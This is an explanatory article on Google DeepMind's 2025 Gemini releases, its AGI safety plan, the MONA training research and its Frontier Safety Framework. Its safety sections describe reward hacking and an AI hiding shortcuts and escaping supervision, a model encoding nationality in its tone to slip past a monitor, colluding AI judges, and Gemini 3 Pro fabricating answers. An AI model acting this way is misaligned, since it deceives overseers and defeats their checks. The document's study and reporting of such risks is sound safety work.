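# Google DeepMind in 2025: its models, its safety plans and the disputes over its promises

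## The laboratory and what it released in 2025

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, leads it from London, and Koray Kavukcuoglu is its chief technology officer. In 2025 it released two generations of its Gemini models and published a long plan for making more powerful systems safe. Lawmakers and some of its staff accused it of breaking public promises. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It became famous for AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, and gave the combined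 laboratory the job of catching up with OpenAI. Since then, competition with OpenAI and Anthropic has determined how fast the laboratory moves.

The laboratory's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Its safety plan of April 2025 used a stricter definition, a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on non-physical tasks. Meanwhile, it sells frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Google publishes a model card for each one, which describes the model's uses, limits and safety test results, but the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out weeks after the model, and the delay started one of the year's disputes.

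### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and a preview of the faster and cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash in April. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes both as sparse mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that learns to send each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. Google can therefore enlarge the network without running all of it for every token. The models take in text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens at a time, which is enough for all of *Moby Dick*, and 2.5 Pro can process three hours of video.

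The larger change was "thinking". Earlier Gemini models began answering immediately, whereas the 2.5 models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply. Google trained them to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training reinforces whatever scored well. The thinking stage can take tens of thousands of forward passes, or runs through the network. Its length varies with the question, and developers can cap it with a "thinking budget" to save money. Google reported that 2.5 Pro scored 69.0% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, up from 30.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Thinking accounts for only part of that gain, because Google also added more and better code to the training data.

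Deep Think, which Google opened to paying subscribers on 1 August, uses even more computation on each question. While an ordinary thinking model follows one line of reasoning, Deep Think generates several in parallel and can revise or combine them before it answers, according to Google's launch post, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Researchers had tried similar methods before. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* mentions self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Google added reinforcement learning that encourages the model to use the extra lines of reasoning. The launch post does not specify how many lines run at once or how the model chooses among them. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025)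 gives a more concrete description, in which several Gemini agents each propose a program, run it against tests, and then revise their work in light of all the attempts.

Gemini 3 Pro followed on 18 November. It is again a sparse mixture-of-experts model, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as new, not a modification of an earlier model. Google put it into its search engine on the day of release. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, noted in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Google had never done this with a Gemini model before. *Google releases Gemini 3, calling it most powerful AI model yet* noted that OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 less than a week earlier and Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months before.

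Google DeepMind published a comparison of the new model with its predecessor and these two rivals, from which the following scores come.

| Test | What it measures | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert questions across many disciplines | 21.6% | 37.5% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles, easy for people | 4.9% | 31.1% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
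| GPQA Diamond, no tools | Graduate-level science | 86.4% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| MathArena Apex | Very hard contest mathematics | 0.5% | 23.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Finding items on a computer screen | 11.4% | 72.7% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, single attempt | Repairing real software | 59.6% | 76.2% | 77.2% | 76.3% |

The new model improved most on puzzles, contest mathematics and reading screens. It had little room to improve on GPQA Diamond, and on software repair it only caught up with its rivals. ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle test, verified the ARC-AGI-2 scores itself. Testing conditions can change scores considerably. Google's June report gave 67.2% for 2.5 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, well above the 59.6% in the single-attempt comparison.

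Gemini 3's Deep Think mode went first to safety testers and then, on 4 December, to subscribers. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) reported scores of 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution. The ARC-AGI-2 result cost roughly a hundred times as much as Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8% on Humanity's Last Exam with search and code execution. All of these figures soon became outdated. A year later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% on the same exam with tools for Claude Fable 5.2.

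### The Olympiad and the programming contest

The laboratory's best-known result of the year came from an advanced version of Deep Think that the public could not use. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 the model solved five completely and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the cut-off for gold that year.

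Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model worked from the official problem statements, wrote its proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's 4.5-hour limit. In 2024, the laboratory's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal score, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and the systems then ran for two to three days. IMO coordinators graded the 2025 proofs by the criteria they use for students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score.

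Google DeepMind had trained the model with a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and had put general hints about IMO problems into its instructions. The coordinators vouched for the answers but did not review the system or the process that produced them. The programmer Willison (2025) observed that OpenAI had announced the same score on the same five problems two days earlier.

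The version of Deep Think that Google released to subscribers on 1 August was weaker than the gold-medal model. According to Google, the main difference is speed, as the gold-medal model takes hours on a hard problem and the public version is a faster variation meant for daily use. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the public version scored 60.7% on the same Olympiad, or about 25 points, which is enough for bronze (19) but not silver (28). Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%. The comparison may understate Deep Think's lead, because its score comes from a single attempt while the other models' scores are the best of 32. Access required the Google AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). The gold-medal model itself went to a small group of mathematicians and academics. The public version also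 triggered an early warning in the laboratory's tests for knowledge useful in making weapons.

In September another advanced version of Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals within the five-hour limit. That result would have placed it second among 139 university teams, and it included a problem that no team had solved. Willison (2025) reported that OpenAI's models solved all 12.

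### AlphaEvolve

Contest problems have known answers. AlphaEvolve, which the laboratory presented in May, searches for new ones, and it works only where a computer can score a candidate automatically. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats a loop:

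1. It draws a parent program and several other earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, often with their scores.
2. A Gemini model proposes a change to the parent's code. The faster Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies many ideas, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies fewer and better ones.
3. The evaluation function scores the changed program, usually on easy tests first so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
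4. Promising programs go back into the database and become material for later prompts.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, in which the language model supplies the mutations and the evaluator tests their fitness. The language model tends to produce plausible nonsense, but the evaluator gives programs that do not work a poor score. Because it relies on this evaluator, the method cannot handle problems that require a person to run an experiment by hand. Novikov and colleagues report that on more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

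AlphaEvolve's most publicised result concerns matrix multiplication, an operation that computers perform constantly. The textbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. The saving compounds for large matrices, because an algorithm can divide a matrix into a 4×4 grid of blocks, divide each block again, and so on. The work for an n×n matrix then grows as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81 (the exponents are the base-4 logarithms of 48 and 49).

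Other researchers soon refined the method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers within weeks, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improved its accuracy while keeping the count at 48. AlphaEvolve never held the record for very large matrices. By 2024 mathematicians already had an exponent of about 2.371, through methods too unwieldy for practical use. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated method that lowers the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, which Shpilka (2026) has since written up for human readers in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that in November OpenAI released a 111-page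 paper whose main theorem is that no method can have a lower exponent, along with a formal version of the result in Lean.

AlphaEvolve's practical value to Google was in making its computing more efficient. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a heavily used piece of Gemini's code by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The 1% reduction is small, but it is an early example of a Gemini-based system making Gemini faster to train.

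### Genie 3 and the year's other releases

Genie 3, which the laboratory announced in August, generates worlds that a user can move around in. The user types a description, and the model produces video of the scene at 24 frames per second, computing each frame from the preceding ones and the user's latest movement. Further typed instructions can change the weather or add an object. Genie 3 keeps no three-dimensional map. If a user turns away from a house and back, the house looks the same only because the model draws on its earlier frames, and Google DeepMind put that visual memory at about a minute. The world as a whole stays consistent for a few minutes. The laboratory wants to use such worlds to train AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, and the limits it listed at launch matter most for that purpose. Agents can perform only a small range of actions, and the model handles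 several independent agents in one scene poorly. It also cannot reproduce real places accurately, and it rarely renders readable text unless the description includes the words. At launch, only a small group of academics and creators had access.

Other releases that year included the AI co-scientist (February), which uses a group of Gemini agents to propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses. AlphaGenome (June) predicts how a stretch of DNA up to a million letters long regulates genes, including the effect of changing a single letter. Gemini Robotics (March) turns camera images and spoken instructions into robot movements. Gemma 3 (March) is a family of smaller models that developers can download and run on one chip. Google's coding tools included Jules, an agent that writes code, and Antigravity, a programming environment released with Gemini 3 in which agents control the editor, the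 terminal and a web browser. Veo 3 (May) generates video with matching sound, and Google marks its output with SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can detect. In July, after OpenAI's planned purchase of the coding start-up Windsurf fell through, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, and some of its researchers into Google DeepMind, in a reported $2.4 billion deal that included a licence to Windsurf's technology.

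### How users and critics received Gemini 3

Pichai said that more than 650 million people a month were using the Gemini app by the November launch, up from the 400 million in Google's June report. The first reviews of Gemini 3 Pro were strong. It took first place on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reported that analysts put Google in front. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* called the jump on ARC-AGI-2 the most telling score, but also puzzling, because the model still failed some tasks from the easier first edition of the test. Gemini 3 Pro lost some of its lead about a week later, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which took over the top places on ARC-AGI-2 and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, according to *Google's Gemini 3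 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

Many programmers praised the model for building web pages and small applications from scratch, while others went back to Claude or GPT-5 for work on large existing codebases.

The most common complaint about Gemini 3 Pro was that it made things up. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that it answered 53% of the questions on the firm's factual knowledge test correctly, a record at the time. But when it did not have the right answer, it gave a false one 88% of the time instead of declining. The figure was 51% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Andreas Stuhlmüller, whose company Elicit makes research software, also found the model more accurate on average but less careful in the company's own tests. It answered about 95% of questions about scientific papers correctly, compared with 90% for Elicit's existing system,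 but in 6% of cases it wrongly reported that the paper contained no answer.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, ranked the model among the best available but advised people to try it themselves, because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. The model's training data ended in January 2025, and in one session Karpathy forgot to switch on its search tool. The model repeatedly denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it recent articles and pictures, it called them AI-generated fakes and pointed out details that supposedly proved it.

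## The April 2025 plan for making AGI safe

On 2 April 2025, about a week after the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published its plan for preventing the worst harms that AGI could cause. Rohin Shah and 29 co-authors, including the laboratory's co-founder Shane Legg, set it out in the 145-page *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). They call it a research agenda because many of the problems it raises remain unsolved. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) summarised the plan for general readers and announced a public course on AGI safety.

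The plan covers only severe harm, meaning incidents large enough to harm humanity significantly. A fatal self-driving car crash does not count, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes.

### The evidence dilemma and the five premises

Developers of most technologies can release a product gradually and fix problems as they appear, but this approach is too late for severe harm. Before testing a nuclear bomb, for example, the physicists of the Manhattan Project had to rule out by calculation that it would ignite the atmosphere. But early precautions rest on thin evidence and may be useless or even harmful. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term they take from the International AI Safety Report.

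As a compromise, DeepMind plans to work now on risks from capabilities it can foresee and to postpone work on superintelligence, models that edit their own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and models whose goals drift as they learn during use. It considered goal drift remote partly because AI was still much worse than people at learning new skills, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of that ability. Eight months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% on the harder second edition of those puzzles, which weakens the case for postponing work on goal drift.

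The plan also depends on five premises about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues explain what would happen if the first were false. For the other four, the last column is inferred from how the plan uses them.

| Premise | Effect on the plan | If the premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues: more computation and data, learning and search | Protections must fit today's training methods | If progress stalls, much of the research loses its purpose, but the danger also shrinks. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans no longer apply |
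| AI will not stop at human level | AI systems must help people supervise AI | Human reviewers might be enough, and amplified oversight would matter less |
| Powerful AI is plausible by 2030 | Methods that developers could use at short notice come first | The plan would have passed over slower research that offers stronger guarantees |
| AI research may speed itself up | AI must take over more of the safety research | People would have more time, and less need to delegate |
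| Capabilities grow roughly continuously with computation, data and research effort | Developers can test protections on each generation and adjust them for the next | A sudden jump could defeat protections before anyone had tested them |

The second premise has the simplest support. The best chess program is rated 3643, while Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, and no one has offered a convincing reason why other skills should stop at the human level. The evidence for acceleration is weaker. Acceleration depends on what economists call the returns to research, *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, even without more computers. The best data come from computer chess, where one group of economists estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error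 of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other fields were above 1, but the data were too noisy to establish whether *r* really is above 1. Shah and colleagues conclude only that acceleration is plausible enough to prepare for.

As evidence that AI progress is continuous, the plan cites studies in which researchers predicted scores on broad benchmarks to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computation. Jumps on single tasks do happen, but the plan reports only a few in which a model went from guessing to scoring above 90% in one step.

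Hassabis's public timeline was slightly longer than the plan's. In April 2025 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AGI was five to ten years away, and in May, at Google's developer conference, he put it just after 2030. He stressed the same two dangers that the plan addresses, people using AI to do harm and people losing control of increasingly autonomous systems. He worried that competition could become a race to the bottom on safety. To prevent that, he proposed an international research centre modelled on CERN, a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a body like the United Nations to decide how the world uses AGI.

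### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues group risks into four kinds by cause, because the cause determines the remedy. In misuse, the user is the adversary, for example a hacker who gets the AI's help to attack a power station. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that, when asked to buy cinema tickets, hacks into the booking system and takes seats other people already bought. In a mistake, the system causes harm it did not foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. For instance, societies might gradually hand so many political and economic decisions to AI that people lose control.

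The plan sets the last two aside. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, already prevents most disasters from human mistakes, and the authors expect it to work for AI mistakes too. They make partial exceptions for military uses and for research that accidentally produces a dangerous technology. Reducing structural risks requires new norms and institutions, which one company cannot create alone.

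### Preventing misuse

The misuse strategy begins with a threat model, a realistic account of who might attack and which steps AI would make easier for them. The developer uses this to set a threshold, such as the ability to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and tests whether the model has reached it. Nobody can ethically run that test from start to finish, so testers use substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen. They also have to draw out the model's full ability, since a determined attacker would do the same. Researchers once raised scores on a cybersecurity test up to twentyfold by giving models tools, letting them reason in steps and making other changes.

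If the model falls short of the threshold, the developer can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. Otherwise the developer adds several layers of protection. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors look for suspicious use, and only approved users get the riskiest capabilities. Security measures protect the weights, because anyone who steals them can train the model to stop refusing. No single layer is reliable. Refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on a related weakness in image recognition without solving it.

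A red team then attacks the protections, with advantages a real attacker might not have, such as full knowledge of how they work. Its findings go into a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. A red team can measure how hard it is to extract a dangerous answer, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to turn that measurement into an estimate of overall risk. The laboratory applies this strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, its published rules for testing models.

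### Preventing misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* identifies two sources of misalignment. One is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high training score in a way its designers did not intend. The other is that a model can behave well in training but learn the wrong goal, which shows only in new situations. The paper treats a combination of the two as the greatest concern. In one scenario, developers reward a coding model whenever they accept its changes to a program. The model learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code, hides its shortcuts from reviewers, and uses the extra permissions it earns to escape supervision. The paper rates the chance that training produces such a hidden long-term goal as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

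Amplified oversight addresses the first source by using AI to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, experts at first thought it was a blunder. People who train a more capable model will often have the same difficulty judging its outputs. The laboratory favours a form of oversight called debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's answers before a human judge. A lawyer might need weeks to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly check a clause that one copy had identified as flawed. Since each copy wins by exposing the other's errors, honest answers should become the best strategy.

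This works only if a lie is easier to expose than to get away with, but a dishonest debater can split a claim into many parts, one of them false, so that neither side can find the false part. Experiments have also given mixed results. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, it worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In another, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge directly, unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. Training models to debate raised a judge's accuracy by about 4% in a further study. DeepMind still chose debate as its main line of work, largely because of the method's theoretical strengths.

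Robust training addresses the second source of misalignment. Developers search for unusual inputs on which the model might misbehave, and train it to behave well on those too. Good oversight is too expensive to use on every input, so cheaper AI judges do most of the checking and pass difficult cases to stronger judges or to people. This requires judges that can reliably estimate their own uncertainty, which current language models often cannot do. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could one day reveal a model that behaves well only to pass its tests, but DeepMind says it cannot do this yet.

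If a model is misaligned anyway, a second line of defence limits the damage by restricting its permissions and monitoring it constantly, as an employer might do with an untrusted employee.

The safety case for the models of early 2025 was that they were too weak to cause severe harm even if they tried. Shah and colleagues warned that this might soon stop being true.

### MONA: training without long-term reward

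Two pieces of the laboratory's own research from early 2025 test parts of the plan. The first, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), is a training method meant to prevent reward hacking that no overseer notices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its immediate reward and with all the rewards that follow. At step *i* it favours the action with the highest

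*r*ᵢ + expected (*r*ᵢ₊₁ + *r*ᵢ₊₂ + …),

usually with a discount on later rewards. A model trained this way can learn a plan whose early steps make sense only because they set up a later trick. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an overseer's approval, *a*ᵢ:

*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ.

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, without seeing its outcome. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

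*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) tests this on a model that receives a programming request, writes tests for the solution, and then writes code to pass them. Suppose the request is for a function that recognises prime numbers. A good set of tests mixes primes with other numbers, while a lazy set contains ten primes, each with the correct answer "yes". Both sets are correct, so each earns the full reward of 1 at the first step. At the second step, code written for the good tests might pass 60% of them and earn 0.6, whereas a function that always answers "yes" passes all the lazy tests and earns 1. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.6 and 2, so it reinforces writing lazy tests. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, which are equal, so the model gains nothing from lazy tests, even if the overseer never notices the trick.

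The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten runs of each method, and the results were consistent with this reasoning. Ordinary training produced higher rewards than MONA but worse code, as measured by a separate set of good tests. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, describing the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about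 as well as possible without using nationality. This supports the plan's warning that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide bad behaviour. But the monitor may not have been the cause here, because the model still hid nationality in a run where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentioning it.

MONA gives up good strategies that overseers do not understand, so it would probably never find a move like AlphaGo's Move 37. It also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected test answers. Approval has to come from judgement alone. When the researchers based it on the outcome of a simulated decision, the hidden signals came back. Farquhar and colleagues therefore do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough. Shah and colleagues add that it is hard to use in a safety case, because it helps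 most where nobody would have noticed a problem.

### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

One of the plan's interpretability tools, the sparse autoencoder, did badly in the second test. A language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations, in which many concepts overlap. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary of patterns. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match a concept people could recognise, such as deception, and that a complete dictionary would let them inspect everything a model represents.

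In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the laboratory's interpretability team reported a practical test of sparse autoencoders. They compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to recognise one chosen concept from labelled examples, at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt not seen in training. The probes did better and needed little computing power, and the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

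Later work mostly supported that decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which two members of the team co-wrote, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with known patterns, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. In December 2025 the laboratory's team described a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using whatever methods help with specific safety problems. It did not drop sparse autoencoders entirely, and that month it released a new collection of them for the Gemma 3 models.

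This matters little for the plan's monitoring, which can use probes instead. It is a bigger setback for the hope of certifying a model as safe by fully understanding it, which Shah and colleagues already considered out of reach with current techniques. Probes cannot replace sparse autoencoders for that purpose, because a probe finds only the concept it was trained to find.

### Criticisms and replies

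Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the plan's starting point, telling TechCrunch that AGI is too poorly defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Shah and colleagues set the level at the top 1% of skilled adults, but they use it mainly as an illustration, since different harms become possible at different levels of ability. The misuse strategy hardly depends on a definition of AGI, because its tests measure specific dangerous skills. Khlaaf's objection applies more strongly to the timeline, since nobody can check a forecast of AGI by 2030 without agreeing on what counts as AGI.

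Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that there was no evidence that AI could keep improving itself. The paper's argument depends only on the weaker claim that it might. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which is a small step toward self-improvement but far from a self-sustaining loop.

The plan relies on AI judges to supervise other AI models, but a misaligned judge might deliberately let a misaligned model's bad behaviour pass. Shah and colleagues suggest using judges too weak to coordinate with the model, planting fake bad behaviour to see whether a judge reports it, and rewording a model's outputs to remove hidden signals. They also suggest having an earlier model judge its successor, which works only if the earlier model is aligned. They expect these methods to work for models moderately more capable than their overseers, but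 not for superintelligence.

The continuity premise also has opponents, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that self-improvement could lead to what is in effect a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues reply that self-improvement works by adding research effort, so capabilities would still grow smoothly relative to effort, even if they rose very quickly in calendar time. This answers the objection to the premise, but it doesn't give human supervisors any more time. If AI did several years of research in a month, people would have a month to respond, and the plan would then depend on AI doing most of the safety work.

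The paper concedes the last objection, that the plan leaves out governance. It treats governance as at least as important as technical work, because an attacker blocked by one company can turn to a less careful competitor. Dragan and colleagues call for a coordinated international approach. They report that Google DeepMind shares best practices with other companies through groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and works with AI institutes on safety testing. Internally, Legg leads an AGI Safety Council that studies risks and recommends safety measures. It works with a Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams behind them.

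## The Frontier Safety Framework and what its tests found

The April plan's misuse strategy depends on knowing when a model is capable enough to need stronger protections. Google judges this under its Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024 and revised twice in 2025. In 2025, Gemini models set off the framework's warnings in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

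### How the framework works

The framework is built around critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. To define one, staff work out the main ways a model could contribute to such harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need. For cyberattacks, they studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase had cost and how much of it AI could take over.

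Staff then run early-warning tests, such as exam questions, hacking exercises and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. They compare the results with an alert threshold set well below the critical level. Google says the gap should be wide enough that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model is likely to reach the critical level before the next regular tests. This relies on the April plan's premise that capabilities grow continuously.

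When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan, which may involve only more testing. Crossing the threshold does not block a release. If Google finds that the model has reached the critical level, or cannot rule that out, it adds security for the weights and safeguards against misuse, the kinds of protection set out in the April plan. An internal body must approve a safety case before Google releases a model that has reached a critical level. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Gemma can remove its safeguards. For these models, the framework lets Google set aside the recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

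### What versions 2 and 3 changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published on 4 February, recommended a security level for each misuse and AI research threshold, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. The levels were 2 for dangerous CBRN and cyber abilities, 3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and 4 for models that fully automate it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained that the levels were higher for AI research because society might struggle to adapt to the pace of AI development if models that can speed it up spread uncontrolled.

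Version 2 also added deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The relevant abilities are situational awareness (working out and using details of its own deployment) and stealth (getting around basic oversight). At the lower of two levels of these abilities, Google would have an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, monitoring no longer works, and Google was still looking for a remedy.

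Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September, added harmful manipulation, the misuse of a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Axios noted in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its risk categories earlier that year. Version 3 also extended the rules on misalignment. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that a model able to accelerate AI research is a misalignment risk because companies will probably use it to build other AI systems. Google therefore promised to review a safety case before using such a model internally on a large scale, as well as before releasing it. The two levels for stealth and situational awareness remained illustrative, and no release decision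 formally depends on them.

Some commitments became less specific in version 3. Under version 2, a model reached the main cyber level if it cut the cost of a major attack at least tenfold, and the AI research level gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example. Version 3 has neither number. It also omits an earlier sentence saying Google might pause deployment or development, although Google still promises not to deploy models that pose unacceptable risks. Version 2 named three internal councils that could approve response plans, but version 3 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Google did make one commitment firmer. In February it had written that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies did something similar, and in September it dropped that condition.

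In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* added lower "tracked" levels, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm that is significant but not severe, and recommended stronger security for misuse risks. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research group GovAI welcomed both changes but pointed out that Google had not explained how significant harm differs from severe harm.

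### CBRN Uplift Level 1, from Deep Think to Gemini 3 Pro

"Uplift" is the extra help a model gives someone compared with working without generative AI. Under version 2, a model reached CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it could significantly help an actor with few resources to follow scientific protocols, and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. In June 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the alert threshold, and that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach Level 1.

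Deep Think's results soon put that forecast in doubt. Google gave the model a full evaluation because it differed so much from 2.5 Pro, and it beat earlier models on every multiple-choice test of biology and chemistry. An attacker would need the knowledge those tests cover, but that knowledge alone is not enough for an attack. The more important evidence came from 15 experts, eight from inside the company and seven from outside, who tried to get help from the model across the stages of an attack. They estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches at some stages. On 1 August Google DeepMind announced that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that the company needed to study the model further to determine whether it had reached the level itself.

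Google released Deep Think the same day with extra protections. It limited how many requests users could make and trained the model to withhold dangerous help. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including weapons specialists, and Google could close the accounts of serious abusers. The laboratory's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case before launch. The experts had tested the model without these protections, so the alert reflected the model's capabilities rather than the help a subscriber could get from it.

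Seven weeks later, version 3 changed the definition. A model now reaches the level if it gives low- to medium-resourced actors uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated in November that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the level. It did not include the analysis or specify which definition Google had applied. Under the new definition, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold.

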